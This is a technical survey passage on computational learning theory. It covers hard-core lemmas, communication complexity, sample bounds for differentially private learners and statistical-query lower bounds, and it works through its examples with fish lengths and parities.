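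In 2005, Thomas Holenstein doubled the size of the sets, to 200 points in this example. The improvement is possible if the target is hard even for votes that use a cut-off other than one half. Suppose that P has average error at most 0.4, and so average margin at least 0.2, on every set of 200 points. Let θ be the largest margin among the 200 points with the smallest margins. Draw a number t uniformly between −θ and θ, and predict 1 if the votes for 1 outweigh the votes for 0 by more than t.

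This rule makes no mistakes at the other 800 points. At a point with margin m among the 200, it errs with probability at most (1 − m/θ)/2, which averages at most 0.4 over the 200. Some fixed cut-off therefore mislabels at most 80 points, which contradicts the assumption that every vote mislabels at least 100. The factor of two cannot be improved in general, because if the target is easy to predict outside the 200 points and random inside them, votes mislabel about 100.

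Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026), in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, describe a hard core as a way of hiding the target with noise. Replacing the labels of the 800 points outside the core with coin tosses changes 400 labels on average, or 40%. If no member of H then predicts the noisy labels better than chance, each one disagrees with about half of them, and so with at least about 50% − 40% = 10% of the true labels. Noise that hides the target therefore gives a lower bound on error, which is larger when less noise is needed. Gopalan and colleagues prove by convex duality that the best bound of this kind is exact for a range of error measures, including some for targets with more than two labels.

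For circuits, the lemma gives hardness only against smaller circuits. If every circuit of size s is wrong on at least 1% of inputs, there is a core on which circuits of size about γ²s reach accuracy at most 1/2 + γ. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) prove that this loss in size is unavoidable in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting and the tightness of the hardcore theorem*.

The starting example is the majority of k bits. A predictor that reads only half the bits agrees with the majority on fewer than 80% of inputs. Yet on every set containing a fixed share of the inputs, some single bit agrees with the majority more than half the time, by a margin of order 1/√k. With γ = 1/√k, a core can be hard only for predictors that read about γ²k bits.

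The same paper implies that, for some classes, m examples give a learner advantage γ over guessing on every spread-out distribution, but 99% accuracy on the uniform distribution takes on the order of m/γ² examples, up to logarithmic factors. If m examples give that advantage on every distribution, including concentrated ones, m/γ examples are enough for the same accuracy.

A forecaster's mistakes can also form a hard core. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, adjust probability forecasts so that no member of H correlates with the difference between outcome and forecast. If each case is weighted by the probability the forecaster gave to the wrong outcome, so that a forecast of 0.7 gets weight 0.3 when the outcome is 1, then no member of H does appreciably better than chance under these weights. The average weight is the forecaster's error rate,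 so if that rate stays at 20%, the weights define a core of density 20%. *A Uniform Min-Max Theorem* gives a general algorithm for constructing such distributions, and with it a version of the lemma for algorithms instead of circuits.

### Splitting a problem between two people

*Solving One of Many Instances Is Almost as Hard as Solving One* uses the game in both directions to study communication. Alice holds x, Bob holds y, and they want to compute F(x, y) by exchanging few bits. Suppose they instead receive k pairs of inputs, with Alice's inputs all different and Bob's all different, and can choose which pair to answer. The paper proves that this choice saves at most on the order of log k + log n bits, where n is the length of an input.

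The proof works with rectangles, each made up of a set of Alice's inputs and a set of Bob's. A rectangle is solvable if Alice and Bob can handle all its pairs with no more communication than the k-pair problem takes (or with one bit, if that is more). All of Alice's inputs with none of Bob's make a solvable rectangle, since it contains no pairs. A solvable rectangle that contains a random input of either person with probability 1/2 is therefore easy to find. A protocol for k pairs makes a slightly higher probability possible. For every distribution over the inputs of both people, some solvable rectangle contains a random input with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(4k²). By the minimax theorem, there is a single distribution over solvable rectangles such that a rectangle drawn from it contains each input with at least this probability.

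For k = 10 the probability is 0.5025, which guarantees only a 0.5% chance that the rectangle contains both x and y. With 100-bit inputs, the simple voting argument would need about 5.6 million rectangles to be right everywhere. Alice and Bob can avoid going through them all by combining rectangles in a formula of AND and OR gates that is 0 at every input of Alice's and 1 at every input of Bob's. They start from the top. Alice names a branch that is 0 at x at each AND gate, and Bob names one that is 1 at y at each OR gate, until they reach a rectangle that contains both inputs. Each step takes one bit of communication, and the depth of the formula grows only with the logarithm of the number of rectangles.

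Another result in the same paper needs a hard set of inputs for any function that shallow formulas cannot compute. If, under some distribution, every formula of depth d is right with probability below 9/16, then the few most likely inputs carry less than 1/8 of the probability, because a formula could memorise them. The proof removes these inputs and samples a set from the rest on which no slightly shallower formula is right on two thirds of the inputs.

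### Learning from corrupted examples

The predictors can also play against possible targets, with a payoff computed from a whole sample. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) uses this game to build learners for malicious noise, where each example has probability η of being replaced with anything an adversary chooses.

Suppose η = 0.1, and two targets differ only on one species, which makes up a ninth of the catch. Genuine examples of this species fill 0.9 × 1/9 = 10% of the sample. The adversary uses its 10% to show the same species with the opposite label, so the learner sees both labels equally often under either target. A deterministic predictor has to pick one label, so its error is 1/9 on one of the targets. A predictor that tosses a fair coin for that species has error 1/18 on both. Blanc proves that random predictors can achieve error η/(2(1 − η)), half the deterministic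 error, for every class of finite VC dimension.

The learner does not know which examples are genuine, so Blanc defines a score for each pair of predictor and possible target. If a predictor scores at most 0 against the true target, its error on the genuine examples is at most η/(2(1 − η)). The learner needs one predictor that scores at most 0 against every target in the class. The minimax theorem extends to this game because the VC dimension is finite, so it is enough to find, for each known distribution over targets, a predictor whose average score is at most 0.

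The allowed range can be calculated separately at each point. If 60% of the targets, by probability, label a point 1, the predictor may answer 1 with any probability between 2/3 and 3/4. Copying a single random target gives a probability of 0.6, which is too low, and always following the majority gives 1, which is too high. A majority vote of seven random targets gives 0.71, which is within the range. Blanc shows that a mixture of votes by at most seven hypotheses can stay within the allowed range whatever fraction of the targets label the point 1. Because these votes are simple, the number of examples needed for an extra error of ε is of order d/ε², where d is the VC dimension.

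To find the predictor, the learner keeps a distribution over targets, finds the target with the worst score against its current predictor, and moves the distribution towards that target. It repeats this about 1/ε times. The learner has to use votes because no mixture of single members of the class can guarantee the optimal error for every class, even when the VC dimension is 1 and examples are unlimited.

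## The cost of privacy

The predictors mixed in the last section came from a fixed class or from a booster. A learner that protects the privacy of its examples can also supply them, without looking at any data. Feldman and Xiao (2015), in *Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity*, use this fact to prove lower bounds on the number of examples such a learner needs. They turn the learner into a family of predictors, play the point game with that family, and use the resulting distribution to let two people compute a label by exchanging a few bits. If communication theory shows that such a short exchange is impossible, the learner must need more examples.

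Suppose each fish in the sample comes from a different angler, and no angler wants the student's published rule to give away what they caught. The simple fish learner fails this test, because its cut is the exact length of somebody's fish. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes the requirement precise. A randomised learner A is α-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any set T of predictors,

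Pr[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^α · Pr[A(S′) ∈ T].

With α = 0.1, swapping one angler's fish for another changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105. This condition is called pure privacy, to distinguish it from a weaker version discussed later. It applies to every pair of samples that differ in one angler's fish, including pairs that no real catch would produce.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues combined this definition with PAC learning in 2008 and showed that every finite class has a private learner. Their learner uses the exponential mechanism, which outputs hypothesis h with probability proportional to the weight e^(αq/2), where q is the number of examples that h labels correctly. Swapping one example changes each q by at most 1, so each weight and their sum change by a factor of at most e^(α/2). If the class has N hypotheses, the chance that the output mislabels more than a fraction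 Δ of the m examples is at most N·e^(−αΔm/2).

With 1,024 possible length limits and α = 0.1, the mechanism needs 1,986 examples to mislabel at most a tenth of its sample with probability 95%. Without privacy, 29 fish were enough for a comparable guarantee about new fish, however many limits were possible. It was an open question whether a private learner's sample size must grow with the logarithm of N when the VC dimension is 1.

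### Running the learner on a dummy sample

Suppose an α-private learner uses m examples and outputs a predictor with error at most ε at least half the time. Fix a target f and a data distribution D, and let G be the set of predictors with error at most ε. Averaged over samples, the learner outputs a member of G with probability at least 1/2, so some sample gives at least that probability. Replace the examples in that sample, one at a time, with copies of a single dummy example, such as a 10 cm fish with label 0. Each replacement lowers the probability of outputting a member of G by a factor of at most e^α. On the resulting sample of m dummy examples, the learner therefore still outputs a member of G with probability at least ½e^(−αm).

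The dummy sample does not depend on f or D. If we run the learner on it 2 ln 4 · e^(αm) times, the outputs include a member of G with probability at least 3/4, whatever f and D are. For α = 0.1 and m = 50, this means that 412 predictors, produced without any real data, probably include a good one for any given f and D.

Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2014), in *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners*, call such a random family a probabilistic representation of the class. For every target and data distribution, it must contain, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor with error at most ε. The representation dimension, RepDim, is the natural logarithm of the size of the smallest family that achieves this with ε = δ = 1/4. A private learner with error at most 1/4 therefore needs at least (RepDim − 1.02)/α examples.

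To make the bound grow as ε shrinks, Beimel and colleagues put probability 1 − 4ε on the dummy point and spread the other 4ε according to D. An error of ε on this mixture means an error of at most 1/4 under D. Only about 4εm of the examples differ from the dummy, so the number of runs falls to about e^(αεm), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The learner therefore needs on the order of RepDim/(αε) examples. The dummy point is the same device as the heavy point in the bounds of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, used here to limit how many examples have to be replaced.

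The converse also holds. Given a random family of hypotheses, a learner can draw one family and apply the exponential mechanism to it, which takes on the order of RepDim/(αε) examples, up to a logarithmic factor. The representation dimension therefore determines roughly how many examples pure private learning needs, as the VC dimension does for ordinary learning.

The representation dimension can be far below the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Suppose the inspector protects exactly one species out of 2^b. A random predictor labels each species 1 with probability ε/2, independently. It labels the protected species correctly with probability ε/2, and its error on all the others is at most ε with probability at least 1/2. A family of (4/ε) ln(1/δ) such predictors therefore contains one that meets both conditions with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 1/4, that means 23 predictors,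 regardless of the number of species.

A fixed family must contain a good predictor for every target and distribution, so it needs at least b members for this class. Beimel and colleagues show that, for any class on a domain of 2^b points, the logarithm of the smallest fixed family's size is at most a constant times the representation dimension plus a term of order ln b.

### From a family of predictors to a message

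In one-way communication, Alice holds a hypothesis f from the class C and Bob holds a point x. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob must output f(x) correctly with at least a stated probability for every pair (f, x). The protocol's communication complexity is the length of its longest message in bits. Alice can always name f, which takes log₂ |C| bits.

Suppose a fixed family H contains, for every f and every distribution over points, a predictor with error at most ε. In the point game of the last section, played for a fixed f, the player who picks the predictor h now receives 1 − |h(x) − f(x)|, which is 1 if h is right at the point x and 0 if it is wrong. (The formula in Feldman and Xiao's paper lacks the "1 −".) Von Neumann's theorem then gives a distribution P_f over H such that, at every point, a predictor drawn from P_f is right with probability at least 1 − ε.

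Alice knows f, so she can work out P_f, draw h from it with her own coins, and send Bob the position of h in H. Bob then outputs h(x). In the earlier example where the inspector throws back only medium fish, Alice would pick one of three predictors at random, and Bob would be wrong with probability 1/3 whichever length he held. The message has log₂|H| bits, so for a fixed family H, log₂|H| must be at least the number of bits the communication problem requires.

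The family from step one is random and may lack a good predictor for some targets, so Alice and Bob need shared coins. Yao's principle applies to protocols as well as learners. The least communication needed by a shared-coin protocol with error at most η on every pair (f, x) equals the least needed by a deterministic protocol with average error at most η under the worst distribution μ over pairs. It is therefore enough to find, for each μ separately, a deterministic protocol that uses little communication.

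Given μ, let D_f be the distribution of Bob's point when Alice holds f. The shared coins select a family H. With probability at least 1 − δ, H contains a predictor with error at most ε under D_f, and Alice sends its index. Bob is then wrong with probability at most ε + δ − εδ overall. Since this works for every μ, the existence direction of the minimax theorem gives one shared-coin protocol with this error for every f and x. A private learner with m examples therefore yields a protocol with a message of about 1.44αm bits plus a constant, where the factor 1.44 converts natural logarithms to bits.

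Feldman and Xiao also prove the converse. Suppose a shared-coin protocol uses c bits. For each outcome of the coins, every possible message determines a predictor, namely Bob's answer to that message as a function of x. These 2^c predictors form a random family that represents the class. If Bob tosses private coins instead, his most frequent answer to each message gives a fixed family. The communication cost and the logarithm of the family's size therefore agree up to constant factors.

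This gives another way to do the boosting from the last section. Suppose a family only contains predictors with error 1/4. We can convert it to a protocol, repeat the protocol and let Bob take a majority vote, then convert back. The new family has a small error. The minimax theorem, used in the first conversion, replaces the rounds of reweighting.

With the general statement, Feldman and Xiao can use any lower bound from communication theory, regardless of how it was proved. When a lower bound comes with an explicit hard distribution μ, an averaging argument is enough, because the protocol for that μ already contradicts the bound. Both bounds below come with such a distribution.

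### Thresholds and the Littlestone dimension

The imported problem is called augmented index. Alice holds a string of d bits and sends Bob a message of c bits. Bob also knows a position i and the first i − 1 bits of the string, and must output bit i. The string and the position are uniformly random. The message carries at most c bits of information about the string, and this information is the sum over i of what the message reveals about bit i to someone who knows the earlier bits. For a random position, Bob therefore learns at most c/d of a bit on average. To be wrong with probability at most η, he needs at least 1 − H(η) of a bit, where H(η) = η log₂(1/η) + (1 − η) log₂(1/(1 − η)) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability η. So c ≥ (1 − H(η))d, which is about 0.53d for η = 0.1.

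The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of points in which the labels along every branch match some hypothesis in the class. A class with Littlestone dimension d contains the augmented index problem on d bits. Alice follows her d bits down the tree and takes a hypothesis that matches the whole branch. Bob, who knows the first i − 1 of those bits, follows them down the tree and takes the point where he stops. Alice's hypothesis labels that point with bit i, the bit Bob must find.

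For example, let the possible lengths be 1 to 7 and the possible limits 1 to 8, with fish below the limit thrown back. The tree starts at length 4, then branches to 2 or 6, and then to an odd number. If Alice's string is 101, its bits mean that the limit is above 4, at most 6 and above 5, so it is 6. If Bob knows the first two bits, 10, he can follow them to length 5. With a limit of 6, length 5 has the label 1, which is Alice's third bit.

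Thresholds on b-bit numbers have VC dimension 1 but Littlestone dimension b, so a purely private learner needs on the order of b examples. For α = 0.1, error at most 0.1 and failure probability 0.05, the steps above give a lower bound of 208 examples with 64-bit lengths and 3,556 with 1,024-bit lengths, while the ordinary learner needs only 29 in both cases.

The fish lengths in this hard distribution explain the difference. For a given limit, they are the lengths that a binary search for it would visit, so they cluster around the limit at ever smaller distances. An ordinary learner can find the limit from the sample, but a private learner can't let its output depend so closely on a few fish, and without them it can't tell where the limit is.

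Learning halfspaces privately takes more samples. Feldman and Xiao build a tree for halfspaces on a grid with d coordinates of b bits each, by induction on d. They start with a halfspace in d − 1 dimensions whose weights give every grid point a different weighted sum. These sums put the 2^(b(d−1)) points in order. When a new coordinate is added, changing its weight can move the cut to any place in this order in the layer where the coordinate is 1, without affecting the layer where it is 0. The layer at 1 therefore behaves like thresholds on b(d − 1)-bit numbers and adds b(d − 1) levels to the tree.

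The total depth of the tree is (d(d − 1)/2 + 1)b, so learning with pure privacy takes on the order of d²b examples, while the VC dimension is d + 1. For ten coordinates of 32 bits, the tree has 1,472 levels and the VC dimension is 11. The bound is nearly tight, because the logarithm of the number of halfspaces is at most of order d²(log d + b), and the exponential mechanism needs at most that order of examples.

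### Why the hard distribution must correlate f and x

The lower bound from augmented index requires Bob's point x to depend on Alice's hypothesis f. Suppose x and f are independent, and x comes from a distribution D that both players know. The players can then use shared coins to draw a sample of points from D. Alice sends f's labels for those points, one bit each, and Bob runs an ordinary PAC learner on the labeled sample and applies its predictor to x. Kremer, Nisan and Ron used this argument in *On randomized one-round communication complexity* (1999) to bound one-way communication for independent inputs in terms of the VC dimension. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so such a distribution can't force Alice to send more than a constant number of bits.

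When the inputs are correlated, Bob does not know D_f, because it depends on f, so the two can't draw a useful sample together. Jain and Zhang (2008), in *New bounds on classical and quantum one-way communication complexity*, measure how much correlation a hard distribution needs. Their bound, in the form that *On relating one-way classical and quantum communication complexities* (2021) gives it, is of order

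(1/η) log(1/η) · (I/η + 1) · VC,

where η is the error and I is the mutual information between the two inputs, meaning the number of bits that one reveals about the other. In the threshold tree, Bob's point reveals the first i − 1 bits of Alice's limit, so I averages (b − 1)/2. Any distribution that forces a cost of order b on thresholds at constant error must have mutual information of that order.

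A private learner that knows the data distribution D does not need the extra examples, because its family of hypotheses has to work only for D. The logarithm of the size of the smallest such family is at most of order d log(1/ε), where d is the VC dimension and ε is the allowed error. Darnstädt and Simon found that knowing the distribution seldom helps an ordinary learner much. For a purely private learner of thresholds, however, it means the number of examples needed no longer depends on b, the number of bits in each data point.

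The cost also depends on allowing only one message. Sherstov's *Communication Complexity under Product and Nonproduct Distributions* notes that Alice and Bob can compare two b-bit numbers using on the order of log b bits if they may talk back and forth. A learner gets no reply because it has to publish its predictor before the next fish arrives. Sherstov also proves that restricting μ to independent inputs can be just as misleading for two-way protocols. For some function on n-bit inputs, every independent distribution gives only a constant lower bound, although the function requires on the order of n bits of communication.

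In *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*, Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of the message. The holder of x, which comes from a known distribution, must compress it before anyone chooses f. The relevant measure is the dual VC dimension, in which points and hypotheses swap roles. Yao's principle gives a randomised code whose average error is small for every f, but there may be no single setting of its coins that works for all f. Hu and colleagues replace the randomised code with a deterministic one of the same order of length, which they build by repeatedly adding a function that the code can't yet predict.

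### Lines over a finite field

Learning with pure privacy takes many samples when the Littlestone dimension is large, but it can also take many when the dimension is small. Let p be a prime and let the domain be the p² pairs (x, y) of numbers modulo p. Each hypothesis is a line that labels a point 1 when y = ax + b modulo p. Two points determine a line, and both the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension are 2. Feldman and Xiao show that a shared-coin protocol for this class with error 1/5 needs at least log₂ p − 7 bits, so the number of samples needed for pure privacy grows without limit as p grows.

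In the hard distribution, Alice gets a uniformly random line, and a coin toss determines how Bob's point is chosen. On heads, Bob gets a random point of Alice's line, and on tails he gets a random point of the whole plane. If Bob's point were always independent of Alice's line, he could always answer 0 and be right with probability 1 − 1/p.

Suppose Alice's message leaves K lines equally likely. If we twice draw a random line from the K and a random point on it, the two points coincide with probability at most 1/(Kp) + 1/p², because two different lines share at most one point. Two uniformly random points of the plane coincide with probability 1/p². When K is much larger than p, these probabilities nearly agree, so a point on Alice's line looks to Bob almost like a random point of the plane. The probability of any event that Bob can observe differs between heads and tails by at most ½√(p/K).

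There are p² lines, so a message with M possible values narrows them to about p²/M, and the average difference is at most ½√(M/p). With M = p/64 the difference is 1/16, and Bob is wrong about 47% of the time when p is large. Alice has to send nearly log₂ p bits for him to do much better.

### Approximate privacy

Approximate privacy adds a small constant β to the right-hand side of the definition:

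Pr[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^α · Pr[A(S′) ∈ T] + β.

Under pure privacy, if a learner never outputs a predictor on one sample, it never outputs it on any sample, which is why it had to be able to output a good predictor for each target when run on the dummy sample. With β above zero, the learner can output a predictor on one sample and never on a neighbouring one, as long as the predictor's probability is at most β.

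The first step of the proof then fails. Each replacement adds another β, and after m replacements these terms add up to β(e^(αm) − 1)/(e^α − 1). Once this sum passes 1/2, the dummy sample need not produce any good predictor. For α = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶ this happens at 109 examples, so the argument can't be used to prove a lower bound above about 109 for any class.

No such proof could exist for lines, because Feldman and Xiao give an approximately private learner that needs on the order of log(1/β)/α examples for fixed ε and δ, whatever p is. The learner splits the sample into groups. A group with two different points labelled 1 proposes the line through them, a group with one proposes that point alone, and a group with none proposes the all-0 predictor. The learner counts how many groups would have to change their proposals to change the most popular one, and adds random noise to the count.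 It outputs the most popular proposal if the noisy count passes a cutoff, and the all-0 predictor otherwise. Changing one example affects only one group, so it can change the most popular proposal only when the vote is very close, and then the noise lifts the count over the cutoff with probability at most β. The learner also chooses the group size at random, because at some sizes half the groups might contain two points on the line and the other half only one.

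Thresholds also become learnable from far fewer examples, though the number still grows with the size of the domain. Bun, Nissim and colleagues proved in *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (2015) that answering threshold questions about a data set over a domain X requires on the order of log\*|X| examples, and is impossible over an infinite domain. Here log\* is the number of times one must take the logarithm to get down to 1 or below, which is 5 when X is the set of 64-bit numbers. Noga Alon and colleagues later proved that learning any class with Littlestone dimension d takes at least on the order of log\* d examples. *An $\tilde{O}$ptimal Differentially Private Learner for Concept Classes with VC Dimension 1* (2025) nearly matches this lower bound for every class of VC dimension 1.

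The gap is wider for halfspaces. *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (Karni and Tsfadia, 2026) chooses the coefficients one at a time and relabels the sample after each choice, so that some halfspace with the chosen coefficients still fits it. This reduced the sample size's dependence on the dimension d from d^5.5 to d^2.5. With error, failure probability and privacy parameters fixed, and logarithmic factors omitted, the sample sizes compare as follows.

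| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Pure privacy | Approximate privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One protected species among 2^b | 1 | 1 | constant | constant |
| Thresholds on b-bit numbers | 1 | b | b | log\* b |
| Lines modulo p | 2 | 2 | log p | constant |
| Halfspaces, d coordinates of b bits | d + 1 | at least about d²b/2 | d²b | between d + log\* b and d^2.5 · log\* b |

A class has an approximately private learner exactly when its Littlestone dimension d is finite. The first general upper bound on the number of examples needed was doubly exponential in d, and later work lowered it to about d⁶ and then d⁵. Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, reduced it to order d log d. They modify the exponential mechanism so that its list of candidates can depend on the sample, and they favour simpler candidates so that few drop off the list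 when one example changes.

Thresholds need so few examples that several researchers conjectured a general bound polynomial in the VC dimension and log\* of the Littlestone dimension. Stemmer and Tsfadia disproved this in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (November 2026). For every L ≥ 4, they construct a class with VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension L for which an approximately private learner needs on the order of L log L examples, which matches Moran and Yan's upper bound.

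Their proof also starts by replacing examples, but only a few. Nature picks a secret chain of k = L − 2 nested sets of words at random, and each example names a random set in the chain. An accurate predictor for the class can be used to find a word in the largest set, so it is enough to show that a private algorithm can't find one. Any such word first appears at some level of the chain, and the proof blanks out the examples that name the set at that level. Even if all the other sets are known, the missing set then has (k + 1)⁴ equally likely candidates, and different candidates add different words, so the chance of naming a word that first appears at that level is at most 1/(k + 1)⁴.

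With m examples, only about m/k refer to any one set, so restoring them raises the chance of success at that level by a factor exponential in m/k, and the added β terms stay small. The chance of success summed over the k levels remains small until m/k reaches the order of log k, so learning requires on the order of k log k examples. The argument only averages over the random chain and does not use the minimax theorem. The labels come from lines over a finite field, one for each set. The sets are chosen so that, among any three, some two determine the smallest set in the collection that contains all three. If the examples from those two sets are positive, they determine the label of the third example, so the class can't shatter three points and its VC dimension is 2.

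The classes in this proof are enormous, so the result doesn't show how the number of extra examples that privacy requires depends on the number N of hypotheses. Order log N examples are always enough. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026), in *Invited Open Problem*, asked whether an approximately private learner of a finite class ever needs far more examples than the VC dimension. Stemmer and Tsfadia prove a lower bound of order log log log N in a second construction, which has VC dimension 2. For 2^64 hypotheses, log log log N is below 3, while log N is 64.

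## Learners that see only averages or fixed features

Many machine-learning methods use the data only through averages. Gradient descent, for instance, repeatedly averages the gradient of the loss over the data, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Minimax arguments give hard distributions that limit such learners. The same distributions also limit kernel methods and other learners whose predictor is a weighted sum of features chosen before seeing any labels.

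### Asking for averages

Michael Kearns defined the statistical-query model in a 1998 paper. The learner submits a function φ that gives every labelled example a value between −1 and 1, and receives a number within a tolerance τ of the average of φ over the data distribution. Any number in that range is a valid answer, including the least helpful one.

Suppose the harbour student never sees a fish but can put such questions to a clerk, with tolerance τ = 0.05. For a candidate limit c, the student asks what share of the catch was at least c long but was thrown back. The true share is 0 if c is at or above the inspector's limit, so an answer above 0.05 proves that c is too low. With 1,024 possible limits, a binary search takes ten questions. It ends at a limit c for which the answer was at most 0.05, while the answer for the next lower limit was above 0.05. The true limit is therefore c or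 above, and at most 10% of the catch lies between the two, so the student's error is at most 0.1.

A learner with real examples can estimate the answer to a statistical query to within about τ by averaging φ over about 1/τ² of them. Kearns wanted learners that tolerate noise (Reyzin, 2020, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*). Suppose noise flips each label with probability 0.1, and φ takes only the values 1 and −1. At points where φ changes sign with the label, the flips shrink the average to 80% of its true value, and dividing by 0.8 corrects this. At points where φ doesn't depend on the label, the flips have no effect. Every class that can be learned efficiently with statistical queries can therefore also be learned efficiently from randomly mislabelled examples.

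### Separating a source from a reference

Feldman (2016), in *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity*, asks how many queries a learner needs to decide whether its data come from a known reference distribution D₀ over labelled examples or from one of a known set of alternative distributions. A query separates an alternative from D₀ if its averages under the two differ by more than τ. Otherwise, the average under D₀ is a valid answer in both cases, and the learner may learn nothing from it.

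In the corresponding game, one player picks a query, the other picks an alternative source, and the first player wins if the query separates that source from D₀. This is the same game as for the learner that chose its own points, but with averages in place of labels. A randomised cover of size d is a mixed strategy for the first player, that is, a distribution over queries, that wins with probability at least 1/d against every alternative source.

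Nature's mixed strategy is a distribution μ over the alternative sources. Against a given μ, the best single query separates some fraction of the sources, weighted by μ. By von Neumann's theorem, the size of the smallest randomised cover equals the inverse of this fraction under the worst μ. Feldman calls this size the randomised statistical dimension. The theorem applies to finitely many sources even though there are infinitely many possible queries, because only the set of sources a query separates matters, and N sources have 2^N subsets.

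A learner that decides correctly with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least (1 − 2δ)d queries. To prove this, we answer every query with its average under D₀. Suppose that, for some alternative D, the probability that the learner asks a query separating D is below 1 − 2δ. Then with probability above 2δ, all the answers are also legitimate for D. Because the answers are correct for D₀, the learner can choose "alternative" with probability at most δ. So it chooses "reference" with probability above δ when the data come from D, which violates its guarantee.

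The list must therefore separate every alternative with probability at least 1 − 2δ. If the list has q queries, a query picked uniformly at random from it separates any given alternative with probability at least (1 − 2δ)/q. This gives a randomised cover of size q/(1 − 2δ). Every such cover has size at least d, so q ≥ (1 − 2δ)d.

Conversely, d·ln(1/δ) queries are enough if the answers have tolerance τ/2 instead of τ. As in the game with points, the learner draws its queries from its best mixed strategy, which here is the smallest cover. It chooses "alternative" if any answer differs from the average under D₀ by more than τ/2. This never happens when D₀ is the source, and it always happens when one of the queries separates the true source from D₀. For δ = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.8d and the upper bound is 2.3d, so here too, choosing queries based on earlier answers saves little.

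Estimates from real examples are more precise for rare events than a fixed tolerance implies. With 10,000 examples, the typical error is about 0.005 for an event with probability 0.5 and 0.0001 for one with probability 0.0001. Feldman proves the same two bounds for queries answered with this finer accuracy.

### Parities

The parity of a set S of bits is 1 if an even number of the bits in S are 1, and −1 otherwise. On n bits there are 2ⁿ parities, one for each set. Suppose the points are uniformly random, nature picks S uniformly at random, and the reference source labels every point with a fair coin toss.

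For a query φ, let g(x) be half the difference between φ(x, 1) and φ(x, −1). The average of φ under the parity of S minus its average under the reference equals the correlation between g and that parity, which is the average of their product. The 2ⁿ parities are an orthonormal basis for the functions on n bits, so by Parseval's identity the squares of all the correlations sum to the average of g², which is at most 1. Fewer than 1/τ² correlations can therefore exceed τ in absolute value. One query thus separates fewer than 1/τ² parities from the coin tosses, so d is greater than τ²2ⁿ.

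For n = 30 and τ = 0.01, d is above 107,374, so a learner with δ = 0.1 needs about 86,000 queries. The bound needs only the averaging direction, because the uniform distribution over parities is explicit.

The bound on deciding also gives a bound on learning. Every predictor is wrong exactly half the time about coin tosses, so a learner that finds a predictor with error below 0.49 on parities can tell parities from coin tosses with one more query, which measures the predictor's error. By Feldman's general theorem for problems where a query can check the solution, learning a 30-bit parity to error below 0.49 with probability 2/3 takes about 71,600 queries.

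A learner that sees the examples themselves needs about 40 of them. Each labelled point is a linear equation modulo 2 in 30 unknown bits that say which positions belong to S. Any given wrong set agrees with 40 random examples with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so with probability above 99.9% every wrong set disagrees with at least one example, and Gaussian elimination finds S. This method fails when some labels are wrong, and no one knows an efficient replacement. The best algorithm that Reyzin reports for parities with a constant rate of random noise, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes time 2^(O(n/log n)).

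The 86,000 queries mainly add computation. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single sample of about 300,000 examples is enough to answer a fixed list of 86,000 queries simultaneously to within 0.01, with probability 95%. The sample contains far more information than the problem requires, but the learner has to extract it one average at a time.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the Parseval count as intuition for a more general 1994 theorem. Avrim Blum and colleagues defined the statistical query dimension of a class, for a given data distribution, as the largest number d of hypotheses in it whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/d in size, so the hypotheses need not be exactly orthogonal. Reyzin gives a short proof by Balázs Szörényi for queries for the correlation of a function with the target. If A hypotheses all have correlation at least τ with the queried function, Cauchy–Schwarz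 gives (Aτ)² ≤ A + A²/d, so A is at most d/(dτ² − 1). An answer of 0 therefore rules out few hypotheses.

This dimension is large for any class that contains many parities. For example, a decision tree with 1,023 nodes can compute the parity of any 10 out of 1,024 bits. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten, so no algorithm can learn such trees efficiently from statistical queries. Gaussian elimination does not help with general decision trees, and when Reyzin wrote, no one knew how to learn them efficiently from random examples.

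### One data distribution or all of them

In the parity game the data distribution was uniform and the learner could know it, but Feldman's characterisation also covers learners that must succeed on every data distribution. The reference is then any source on which every predictor has error above ε, and the alternatives are all pairs of a target and a data distribution. The number of queries is again d, up to a factor of order log|X|/τ² and smaller logarithmic terms, where X is the domain.

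The upper bound uses the existence direction repeatedly. The learner maintains a guess at the source and draws queries from the smallest cover for that guess. Whenever an answer disagrees with the guess, the learner corrects the guess by reweighting it, as a booster reweights its examples. Once some predictor has a small error under the guess, one more query checks whether its error is also small on the data. For τ = 0.1 and 64-bit points, the learner makes at most about 162,000 corrections, or about 2,500 if it knows the data distribution.

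Knowing the data distribution can also reduce d itself. For ordinary learners, some single data distribution is always nearly as hard as the whole problem. Feldman answers an open question by showing that this is not always true for learners that use statistical queries. The proof uses the lines modulo p from the section on privacy.

As in the privacy bound, nature picks a random line and draws half of the data from it and half from the whole plane. In the reference source, both point and label are uniformly random. Different lines share at most one point, so a query that detects one line gives little information about the others. Any query's average under a line's source differs from its average under the reference by at most 4√(2/p), averaged over the lines. For the prime p = 2⁶¹ − 1, that is about 2⁻²⁸. At tolerance 2⁻¹⁴, one query can therefore distinguish at most a fraction 2⁻¹⁴ of the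 lines from the reference, and a learner needs about 8,190 queries to do noticeably better than guessing. In general, the bound grows as the fourth root of p.

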